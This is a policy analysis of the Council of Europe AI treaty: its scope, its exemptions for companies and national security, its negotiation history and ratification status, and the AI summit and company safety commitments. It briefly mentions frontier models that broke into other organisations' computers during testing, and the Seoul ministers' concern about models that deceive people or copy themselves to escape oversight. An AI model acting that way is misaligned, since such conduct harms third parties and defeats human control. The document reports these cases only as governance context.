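People in Europe could rely on the AI treaty indirectly. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention, as Stoyanova notes, so it could use the AI treaty's principles to decide a case about, say, privacy. This could help someone with a complaint against Britain or an EU member state, but not someone with a complaint against the United States.

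The treaty also has no rules specifically for frontier AI. It sets no threshold for computing power, and it does not require governments to make developers test models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft or report serious incidents. Its general duties cover frontier models because they count as AI systems, but those duties give a regulator little to enforce. The preamble leaves room for more specific agreements later.

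The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 show how the treaty's general duties might work. Like the AI Act, the treaty exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. But its exemption ends when testing could interfere with human rights, and a test in which a model breaks into other organisations' computers could expose private data. The treaty could therefore cover such a test more easily than the AI Act. Its requirements would be much vaguer, though, because both developers are private companies. A party would have to address the risk, but by whatever means it had chosen. Parties must also exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research, which could give the US, UK and EU a way to share information about such cases if all three ratified the treaty.

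### Public bodies and private companies

Article 3 divides AI activities into two categories, and each party must apply the whole treaty to the first, which covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. The explanatory report defines public authorities broadly, from supranational bodies to town councils. The private actors include contractors and private providers of public services, so a government cannot avoid the treaty by outsourcing a decision.

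For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and duties to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

A party that chooses other measures for the private sector still has a binding duty, and merely acknowledging the risks would not meet it. Hoxtell therefore goes further than the text in describing the private sector as excluded from the treaty. However, the Council of Europe's explanatory report accepts voluntary measures, so a government could try to comply by encouraging companies to sign a code of conduct.

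A federal country can also limit its commitments by making a reservation, the only kind the treaty allows, that reflects how its constitution divides power. The treaty must still apply to the central government. On matters that belong to the constituent states, the central government would have to send them the relevant provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. Such a reservation would matter a great deal in the United States, where the states run unemployment insurance and food aid.

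### A fraud detector and a hiring tool

Suppose a national welfare agency pays a contractor to run a model that scores claimants for risk of fraud. The model flags a woman who shares an address with three other claimants, and the agency stops her payments.

Her government must apply the whole treaty here, whichever option it has chosen for companies, because the contractor is acting for a public body. The government needs a system for assessing the model's risks, including the risk that it singles out poor or crowded households. The woman must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision, and have somewhere to complain. The article on chatbots would not necessarily entitle her to notice that AI was involved, since she never dealt with the model directly. The agency could not plausibly call the case a matter of national security, and the treaty still covers ordinary criminal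 investigations.

If the contractor sells the same model to a private insurer, the duties that apply depend on the government's declaration. If an American state ran the welfare agency and the United States had made the federal reservation, the federal government might only have to encourage the state to comply.

Suppose a private retailer uses software to rank job applicants and it puts a 58-year-old man near the bottom. If his government has chosen to apply the treaty to private actors, it must ensure he has much the same protection as the welfare claimant. That would include records of how the retailer uses the software, enough information to contest the result and a way to complain. The government could argue that the software has no significant effect on his rights, but this would be hard to defend if the software keeps him out of work because of his age.

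If the government has chosen other appropriate measures, it could rely on its existing law on age discrimination, guidance for employers and a voluntary industry code. The man could still sue for discrimination. But he might never learn that software had ranked him, and the treaty would not clearly require his government to make the retailer tell him. If he had applied to a city council instead, he would have the treaty's full protection under either option.

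Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, because a government can use many kinds of measures under either. The hiring example suggests that the difference lies mainly in the rights to information and complaint. A government that applies the treaty's duties must show how it meets each one, while a government that uses other measures has to defend only its overall approach. The choice matters less in the EU, because the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to hiring software from December 2027 whichever option a government chooses.

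### The dispute over companies

The best account of the negotiations comes from Hoxtell, who interviewed participants in the summer of 2025, including a government negotiator and a Commission representative. The account is based on seven interviews and some press reports, and outsiders cannot check it against the official record. In April 2025 the negotiating committee's secretariat told Stoyanova that individual states' positions were not public.

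The early drafts were much stricter on companies. The first, from June 2022, covered both public and private actors. It gave people affected by AI the right to access records and the right to human review, and it set out several levels of risk, with bans at the highest. Stoyanova found that the risk levels had been removed by January 2023. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of the individual rights.

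By then the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. From the start, American officials said they could accept binding rules only on the public use of AI, including use by government contractors. Congress had passed no AI statute, so the Biden administration could not have kept a promise to regulate companies generally. The Americans therefore proposed that the treaty exclude companies unless a government opted to include them.

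Canada, Japan and the UK supported the American position. All three wanted a flexible treaty that many countries could join, but Hoxtell does not give separate reasons for each. The opt-in suited the UK, which was not planning a general AI law.

The Commission wanted an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government declared them exempt. Its officials argued that AI threatens people's rights whoever uses it, and that a treaty limited to the public sector would achieve too little. The opt-out was also closer to the AI Act, which covers both public and private organisations.

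The Act was also the reason the Commission slowed the talks. When the talks opened in 2022, EU lawmakers were at a critical stage in negotiating the Act, and the Commission did not want to agree to a treaty that might conflict with it. The member states gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate that November. The delay annoyed other delegations but helped the Commission bring ideas from the Act into the treaty, such as matching duties to the level of risk and telling people when they are dealing with AI.

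The dispute over how the treaty should apply to companies was still unresolved at the end of 2023. On 18 December, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with three options. The first would have covered public and private activities on the same terms. The second would have applied the treaty to public bodies and required governments to take "appropriate steps" on private ones. The third would have covered both in principle but let governments deal with private risks "progressively".

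Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in won, with one concession to the Commission, the compulsory declaration. Judging by the final text, the Commission seems to have got somewhat more. Article 3 requires a government to address the risks from companies, explain publicly how it will do so and report on the results, whereas a pure opt-in would have let it comply while doing nothing about companies. The Americans got the freedom to choose how to address those risks. They could also sign without openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty, an exemption Hoxtell says would have been politically awkward.

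Companies said fairly little. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the observers. Business representatives asked for a narrow definition of AI in line with the OECD's and for consistency with the AI Act. They saw early on that the treaty would not directly impose new duties on companies, and their attendance fell sharply after the July 2023 draft.

### The dispute over national security

The United States wanted the treaty to cover more national security activity than the EU did. American officials expected the treaty to be open to any government. According to Hoxtell, they reasoned that duties on security agencies would keep out countries such as China, which would not accept such duties. They also thought that governments that respect human rights should not use national security as an excuse for exceptions, especially if the treaty would set a global norm.

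The argument about China is weaker than it sounds, because a country that did not take part in the negotiations can join only by invitation and with the consent of every existing party. This rule was already in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft, so a single party could have kept China out without a clause on national security. The argument about norms is stronger, because an exemption weakens the example a treaty sets regardless of who joins.

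The Commission had little choice, since national security is the responsibility of the member states. Its original proposal for the AI Act had excluded only military uses, but the member states insisted on exempting all defence and national security work. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the Strasbourg talks. The Americans eventually accepted that the EU and others would not change their position.

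A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whether an intelligence agency or a private company carries them out. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, as defence is outside the Council of Europe's work in general. The national security exemption depends on the purpose of the activity, so a party need not apply the treaty when an intelligence service uses face recognition to track a foreign agent, but must apply it when the police use the same software to find a shoplifter.

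Other human rights law still applies to exempt activities. Under the treaties a country has joined, surveillance that interferes with people's rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. But the AI treaty gives no outside body the power to check whether a government is really protecting national security. The treaty's risk assessments, remedies and reports would not cover some of the uses of AI most dangerous to individuals.

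### What changed after December 2023

The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft used square brackets to mark wording that governments had not yet agreed on. It does not list which governments made each proposal, but comparing it with the final treaty shows which proposals were kept.

| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Three options, from equal coverage to "appropriate steps" | A duty to address the risks, and a declaration of how |
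| National security | Four options, three of them limited to "essential" interests | No such limit |
| Bans | A duty to set up mechanisms for bans, moratoria or other measures | A duty to assess whether they are needed |
| Risk assessments | Publication of some information, where appropriate | Documentation, with no general duty to publish |
| Whistleblowers | An article on protecting them | No article; the explanatory report suggests protection as an option |
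| Health and the environment | An article on preserving health and possibly the environment | A mention in the preamble |
| Complaints by affected people | In brackets | Kept |
| EU votes in the Conference | As many as the number of its member states that join | No rule on votes |

Most of these changes made the treaty looser. The brackets mean that many of the stricter provisions were proposals that failed to win agreement, not promises that governments later withdrew. The treaty kept the right to complain and a version of the duty to assess risks, which Hoxtell counts as a success for civil society groups.

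Hoxtell also credits these groups with the final wording on national security, which describes exempt activities as consistent with international law and respectful of democratic institutions. Their influence may have come earlier, since all four options in the December draft already referred to international law. In three of them, a government could use the exemption only "if" its activities complied. The final treaty changes "if" to "with the understanding that", so a government could more easily claim the exemption even when its compliance was in doubt. The explanatory report uses firmer wording, under which exempt activities must comply.

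### Breadth over depth

As the talks ended in March 2024, civil society groups and experts asked governments in an open letter to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. They wrote that leaving companies out would give those companies "a blank check". A separate letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken suggested that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States could seek an exception for itself rather than ask all other countries to give up safeguards they were prepared to accept.

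That alternative was reasonable and would have left stronger duties in place for everyone else. But it would have required the United States to exempt its companies openly, which the final wording allowed it to avoid.

The EU's data protection supervisor warned that the treaty's provisions were so general that countries would apply them differently, and that it set no "red lines" against unacceptable uses of AI. A network of national human rights institutions objected to the treaty's gaps on companies and national security, and to its weak oversight.

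Critics also complained about how governments had negotiated. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry could attend the full meetings, but only governments and the EU could join the group that drafted the text. Officials defended this as faster and more candid, since delegates' positions had been leaking to the press. Hoxtell reports that the Commission at first favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU member states sided with Britain and the United States. Stoyanova points out that confidential drafting is normal at the Council of Europe. But Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that the drafting group settled some of the hardest questions about scope at the end, which left the full committee no time for meaningful debate.

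Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, was reporting for the legal affairs committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments and advises on treaties. The committee welcomed the treaty but called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". It proposed letting governments set the treaty aside for national security or defence only when necessary. It also wanted to protect whistleblowers, restore the duty to create mechanisms for bans, and give oversight bodies the power to investigate. The final treaty contains none of the committee's amendments.

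The committee did not want governments to reject the treaty over these faults. It urged the Council of Europe's members to apply the full treaty to companies when they ratified it, and hoped that regular reports and peer pressure would persuade others to follow. The explanatory report expresses a similar hope that countries which start with other measures will change their approach as their rules on companies develop, but neither hope is binding on governments.

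Supporters of the compromise replied that a treaty many countries could join was better than a demanding one that few would accept. The Commission took this view despite its fight over companies, as did Germany, France, Spain and several other EU member states. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued the rules had to be binding but flexible enough to fit different legal systems. Supporters had some reason for optimism because the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty also began with general rules and later spread well beyond Europe.

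The EU lost little by accepting flexible wording. Its negotiators knew that the AI Act would bind companies in their own countries whatever the treaty required, and that complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty. People in countries with no AI law of their own lost more. In Britain, a stricter treaty might have obliged the government to give rejected job applicants rights they still lack, but British negotiators were among those who asked for the looser text.

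## What does the joint signature commit the three to, and what does it signal?

Signing the Framework Convention gave the United States and the United Kingdom almost no new duties. A government does not have to assess risks, offer remedies or submit reports under the treaty until it has ratified and the treaty has entered into force. The EU has ratified, but its duties have not started either, because too few others have ratified for the treaty to enter into force.

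### What a signatory owes

Signing a treaty subject to ratification creates one obligation. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work, the signing state must not defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The state can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty takes effect, unless that is unduly delayed.

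The rule matters most when a government could defeat a treaty's purpose before the treaty takes effect. For example, a country that had signed a treaty to return a looted painting could not sell the painting before ratifying. Only states can join the Vienna Convention, but the EU's courts apply this rule to the EU as well. In 1997, one of those courts annulled an import duty that the EU had imposed on Austrian gearboxes days before a trade agreement banning such duties took effect.

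It is harder to see how a government could defeat the purpose of the AI treaty, because most of the articles require governments to adopt or maintain protective measures, and a signatory that adopts none leaves things as they were. President Trump's cancellation of Biden's AI order probably did not breach Article 18, and neither did Britain's failure to introduce an AI bill. A government that used AI to falsify an election might breach Article 18, but would already be violating other human rights obligations.

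The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has never ratified it, but the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary international law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. American governments have acted as though Article 18 is one of these provisions. In 2002 the Bush administration told the United Nations that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court and therefore had no legal obligations from President Clinton's signature. The first Trump administration sent a similar notice about the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. People often call this "unsigning", although the signature stays on the record.

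### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

On 23 October 2026, the entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories. Of these, only the EU had ratified the convention.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three member states. Even if four had ratified the day after the Dutch record, the treaty could not enter into force before 1 February 2027. If four ratified in December, it would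 enter into force on 1 April.

Some web pages misstate the treaty's status. In August 2025, Werner (2024) updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* to say that the treaty would enter into force that November and that Britain, France and Norway were among the countries that had ratified it. None of the three had ratified it, and France has not signed it.

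France cannot ratify the treaty on its own. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the EU's ratification, states that "only the Union should become a party" because the treaty overlaps so much with the AI Act and other EU law that joining it could affect the EU's common rules. In such cases, only the EU has the power to conclude an international agreement.

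The treaty's national security exemption made this argument easier to make because the AI Act has a similar one, as the European Commission pointed out. If the treaty had covered national security, the member states would have had a strong case for joining alongside the EU. Their ratifications would then have counted towards the three ratifications required, though 27 national procedures could have taken years.

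The Council of the European Union left member states one way to join later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join too. But the parties will settle the voting rules only after the treaty enters into force, so member states that join this way cannot provide any of the ratifications still needed to bring it into force.

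The three ratifications must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The fourth ratification could also come from Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay or the United States, so the treaty could enter into force without ratification by the United States or the United Kingdom.

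At a meeting in April 2026, Moldova, Canada and Israel reported efforts to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Of these, only Moldova would count towards the three Council of Europe member states that must ratify. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but it wants to change Swiss law first and gave itself until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for consultation.

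### How the EU ratified

The EU took 20 months from signature to ratification. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Parliament could accept or reject the treaty but not change it. Member state governments approved ratification in the Council of the EU on 21 April. National parliaments did not have to vote, because the EU was joining without its member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU completed ratification on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova.

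Support in the European Parliament ran from the centre-right to the left. HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026), which compiles official voting records, shows that every voting member of the European People's Party, the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens was in favour. Opposition came mainly from two groups further to the right, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, while most of the European Conservatives and Reformists abstained. Because the EU could apply the treaty through its existing laws, the vote is weak evidence of support for stricter rules.

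If the EU gets its 27 votes and only four others join, it will have 27 of the 31 votes in the Conference. However, the parties must agree the Conference's rules by consensus, so any of them could block that allocation. Britain could bargain over the rules if it ratified in time to take part, but if it joined later it would probably have to accept what the others had agreed.

### Three declarations on companies

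By October 2026 only the EU, Norway and Ukraine had made the compulsory declaration on private companies. Britain and the United States don't have to make it until they ratify.

Norway made the simplest declaration, stating when it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles and duties to private actors without conditions. Ukraine chose the looser option, "other appropriate measures", when it signed in May 2025. It also declared that the treaty would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regained full control.

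Under the declaration, the EU will apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and other EU laws "may also apply". The EU can therefore present its own laws as its way of meeting the treaty, and companies in Europe have no separate treaty rules to follow.

But the AI Act and the treaty do not match exactly. The treaty's duties on remedies can apply to systems outside the Act's high-risk category, where the EU may have to rely more on data protection and equality law. The declaration also mentions companies that sell, supply or use AI in the EU, but not those that only develop it there. A European firm that builds a surveillance system solely for export could therefore fall outside the declaration, even though the treaty covers a system's whole life.

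Soon after the EU ratified the treaty, the AI Omnibus postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later. If the treaty enters into force before then, the EU will have promised to implement it through rules that are not yet in effect. This may not be a breach, since the treaty is flexible and other EU laws protect people in the meantime. Still, the EU would have to explain the gap in its first report to the other parties.

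The treaty could also make it slightly harder for the EU to weaken the AI Act, because the EU would then need another way to meet its treaty obligations. It would not prevent changes like those in the Omnibus.

### Britain has not set a date

The British government can ratify the treaty without passing a law. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, it must first lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, which are days when both Houses meet. Neither House has to hold a vote, and the government can ratify if neither votes against the treaty in that time. If only the Lords object, ministers can ratify after explaining why they should. If the Commons objects, ministers must give the same explanation and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can block a treaty indefinitely by objecting each time, but it cannot amend the text.

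In October 2024 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the Lords that the treaty would go before Parliament "in the usual way", but that "it will not happen overnight". He also called the government's planned AI bill "a different proposition", so ratification did not have to wait for the bill (Hansard, 2024).

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who advises a law firm on AI, has repeatedly asked for a date. When he asked in February 2026, Lord Leong answered for the government by listing the international bodies that Britain works with but gave no date, as Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records. In June another minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, also gave no date. She replied that the treaty is flexible, creates no new human rights obligations and gives governments "broad discretion" over how to apply it, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

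The UK government has been clearer about how it would apply the treaty. Lloyd wrote in a March written answer, the UK Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), that the government plans to use existing human rights law and sector regulators in a "proportionate, innovation-friendly way". This suggests that Britain would choose other appropriate measures for companies, as Ukraine did.

However, the Ministry of Justice had earlier said that ratification would improve protection. Clement-Jones quoted its promise that existing laws and measures "will be enhanced" once the treaty takes effect in the UK, according to Hansard's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). He asked which laws would change and what new powers regulators would get. Ministers have not reconciled that promise with their later emphasis on existing law. Britain could have ratified within months if existing law is enough,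 and the government has yet to say what, if anything, is missing.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that a new prime minister took office in the summer of 2026 and promoted the AI minister to attend Cabinet. Its September report gave the government two months to respond. Privacy International complained in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline had passed "with no commitments". The complaint was about AI legislation, not the treaty, but it gives little reason to expect the new government to hurry.

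### The American signature after Biden

Biden's State Department signed the treaty two months before the 2024 presidential election, but he left office without sending it to the Senate for the two-thirds vote that a formal treaty needs. Even after such a vote, the president decides whether to ratify. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 therefore does little to advance ratification, because the Senate cannot take up the treaty until a president submits it.

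The United States could join the AI treaty without the two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress can approve an international agreement by ordinary law, with simple majorities in both chambers. A president can also rely on existing law, as Barack Obama did in 2013 to join the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury pollution. A future president might argue that federal agencies can already meet the AI treaty's duties, and could make the federal reservation to limit what the treaty requires of the states. But senators would probably object, and a later president could withdraw.

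The Trump administration has not publicly renounced the signature the way it renounced the Arms Trade Treaty. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration complained that too many international efforts on AI promoted burdensome regulation or values at odds with American ones, but it did not name this treaty. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. The list included the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional law, but not the AI treaty.

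The US signature therefore remains in effect. While it does, the United States has a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and a later president could ratify the treaty without signing it again.

### Shared values or a cheap promise?

Officials said at the time that the three signed because they shared democratic values. The US State Department (2024) described the treaty as a "shared baseline for rights-respecting AI activities by governments". Vallance said it would help ensure AI develops in line with British values. All three had supported the principles before, and their governments negotiated over them for two years.

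The best evidence for this reading would be governments taking on burdens for the sake of those values. Norway did so to some extent by promising immediately to apply the treaty's duties to companies. The EU made a similar promise but relied on a law it already had. The American statement mentioned only governments' use of AI, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has ratified the treaty. Signing is also a poor guide to democratic commitment. Georgia signed on the same day as the three, a few months after its law against foreign-funded groups had halted its bid to join the EU.

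Perhaps the three could sign together because the treaty requires so little of them. British ministers have come close to saying this. Vallance told the Lords that the treaty could work without "new red tape", and Lloyd cited the broad discretion it allows to argue for keeping the current system. Critics made the same point when they objected to its loopholes and lack of enforcement, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

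*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the jurisdictions it examined had negotiated or signed the treaty, and that none had acquired a duty aimed specifically at general-purpose AI by doing so. The treaty does impose duties, but they cover AI systems in general.

The American federal government might have to change little to comply with the treaty. In an April 2025 memo, Trump's budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, maintain human oversight and give people a way to appeal. These rules resemble much of what the treaty requires of public bodies, though agencies can waive some of them and a memo is easier to cancel than a treaty.

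If countries ratified the treaty and then changed nothing, that would be strong evidence that the promise required little of them. Switzerland's plan to amend its law before ratifying is evidence against this, since at least one government has concluded that it cannot comply under its current law. On balance, the treaty's loose wording best explains why governments with such different laws could all sign on the same day. It does not explain why two of the three have not ratified, unless they also see little to gain from ratifying.

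### The EU's model

EU leaders presented the treaty as a way to spread their own rules. When the EU signed, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", Eunews reported. Earlier that year, the European Commission had argued that the treaty would promote "key concepts from the Union approach" among other countries. The two members of the European Parliament responsible for the treaty also linked it to a "European model", according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

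These statements show what the EU hoped for, or at least how it wanted to present the treaty at home. The treaty follows the EU's approach less closely than they suggest. It does not require the Act's bans, risk tiers or fines, and the EU argued for covering companies by default but did not succeed.

The treaty would be spreading the EU's model if other countries passed similar laws because of it. That will be hard to prove for most of the European signatories outside the EU. Of the 15 Council of Europe members in that group, seven want to join the EU and would have to adopt its law anyway. Three more, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, take on much of the EU's market law through an existing agreement. Ukraine, one of the seven, still chose the treaty's looser option on companies.

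Japan is a better test because it has no such reason to follow the EU. In May 2025, three months after signing the treaty, it passed an AI law that promotes the technology and does not fine companies. South Korea and Egypt, which have not signed, told the Council of Europe in April 2026 that the treaty was a valuable international reference. That shows some influence, but a country can use the treaty as a reference without copying the AI Act.

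Britain may have signed partly for a more practical reason, to keep a say in rules that the EU would otherwise write without it. In another written answer, the UK Parliament's *Council of Europe* (2025), a Foreign Office minister argued that Council of Europe treaties help the UK cooperate with European partners and shape international norms now that it has left the EU. Britain had signed 151 of these treaties by then.

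### A common front towards China

China did not negotiate the treaty and has not signed it, while the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan all have. The treaty could therefore look like an attempt by democracies to set global rules before China does. American negotiators had China in mind when they argued, unsuccessfully, that the treaty should cover national security.

The final treaty contains no controls on exports to China and no common policy on Chinese AI companies. The State Department's statement on the signing did not mention China. Other countries can ask to join once the treaty is in force, and a Chinese application would force the parties to decide whether they want a global treaty or one limited to a select group of countries.

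The evidence so far suggests that China influenced the American negotiating position, but it does not show that the three signed to oppose China. A refusal to invite China would support that interpretation, especially if the parties also agreed to keep out Chinese surveillance technology or pressed countries that buy it to join.

### One president's promise and the cybercrime precedent

The American signature may reflect only Biden's policy, which Trump does not share. Clement-Jones hinted at this in March 2025 when he listed the United States among the signatories, "albeit under the previous Administration". By then, Trump had cancelled Biden's AI order, and his government had joined Britain in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. A formal notice that the United States will not join the treaty would confirm this reading. Sending the treaty to the Senate would be strong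 evidence against it.

Doing neither is weaker evidence than it seems, because ratification often takes years even under a supportive president. The United States signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, another Council of Europe treaty, in November 2001. President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate two years later, and the Senate consented in August 2006. Bush ratified it the following month, but Britain did not ratify it until 2011.

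| | Budapest Convention | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 23 November 2001 | 5 September 2024 |
| Signatures on the first day | 30 | 10 |
| Ratifications needed | Five, including three by Council of Europe members | The same |
| Ratifications after 25 months | Four | One |
| Entry into force | 1 July 2004 | Not before February 2027 |
| United States | Ratified in 2006 | Signed only |
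| United Kingdom | Ratified in 2011 | Signed only |

The AI treaty is behind the Budapest Convention, but the comparison slightly understates its progress. Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania brought the Budapest Convention into force. All but Albania are now in the EU, so they could not ratify the AI treaty separately. The EU's single ratification also covers 27 countries, more than the Budapest Convention did when it took effect.

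The bigger difference for the United States is that it benefits less directly from the AI treaty than from the Budapest Convention. Countries that join the Budapest Convention must outlaw hacking and help one another obtain electronic evidence, so an American investigator whose suspect keeps data in Romania benefits when Romania joins. The AI treaty mainly requires a government to protect people within its own jurisdiction and gives American agencies no comparable tool.

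The Bush administration could also tell the Senate that existing American law met the Budapest Convention's requirements. It attached a reservation to protect the states' powers and stayed out of an additional protocol on racist material online over free speech concerns. A later president could join the AI treaty in the same selective way, but would have little to offer the Senate in return for its consent.

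Biden's signature will not expire if ratification is delayed. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948, under Harry Truman, for example, and ratified it in 1988, under Ronald Reagan.

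## What have the AI summits agreed, and who refused to sign?

Governments issued declarations at AI summits in Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The EU endorsed all four, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration. A summit declaration needs no ratification, so governments can agree on one much faster than on a treaty and abandon it just as fast. None of the four assigns anyone to check whether governments keep their promises.

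| Document | US | UK | EU | China | Countries and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 29, later 30 |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 11, plus AI companies |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 11 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 28 |
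| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 60 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 91 |

### Bletchley Park

The governments at Bletchley agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because people lose control of a model. The UK Government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries. Participants promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies that reflect them.

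The promise about domestic policies required little of the signatories, because the declaration states that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". The EU could pass the AI Act and Britain could decline to legislate without either breaking the promise. The declaration only "encourages" companies to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

A smaller group, without China, went further on the second day. In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing new models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute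 access before release had yet to do so; this broke no rule.

### Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the second summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which calls for interoperability between their rules. They also signed a Statement of Intent that led to a network of government testing institutes. China joined the talks on safety, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but signed none of the texts.

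Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed a more specific document, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. They said severe risks could come from models able to give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and from models able to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

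The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They might have agreed, for example, that a developer must not release a model that could guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent unless the model has effective safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats setting common thresholds as a key next step for the summits, since governments that share them could also agree on how to respond when a model crosses one.

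The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. The ministers had called the proposals an "ambition", so strictly speaking nobody broke a promise. But the plan was the most precise task that governments had set themselves at any of the summits, and there was no permanent secretariat to continue the work when the host and agenda changed.

### The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments

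Sixteen companies made more detailed promises in Seoul than the governments did. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit.

In the framework, a company must set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and explain how it will keep its models below them. If it cannot keep them below, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It must tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, but can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. It must also explain "how,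 if at all" outsiders help to judge whether it is complying, so it could answer that none do.

Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight had failed to honour the commitment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that all three Chinese signatories were among them. METR's list also omits IBM, Samsung and Mistral, the only EU company among the 20. Some of these companies could argue that they do not build frontier models, the only kind the commitments cover.

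Publishing a framework is also the easiest part to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), part of a scientific review that began at Bletchley, reports that many of the frameworks do not connect what a model can do with the harm it might cause. It also cites a study of companies' earlier voluntary commitments, which found that the companies had done best on measures such as watermarking AI content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

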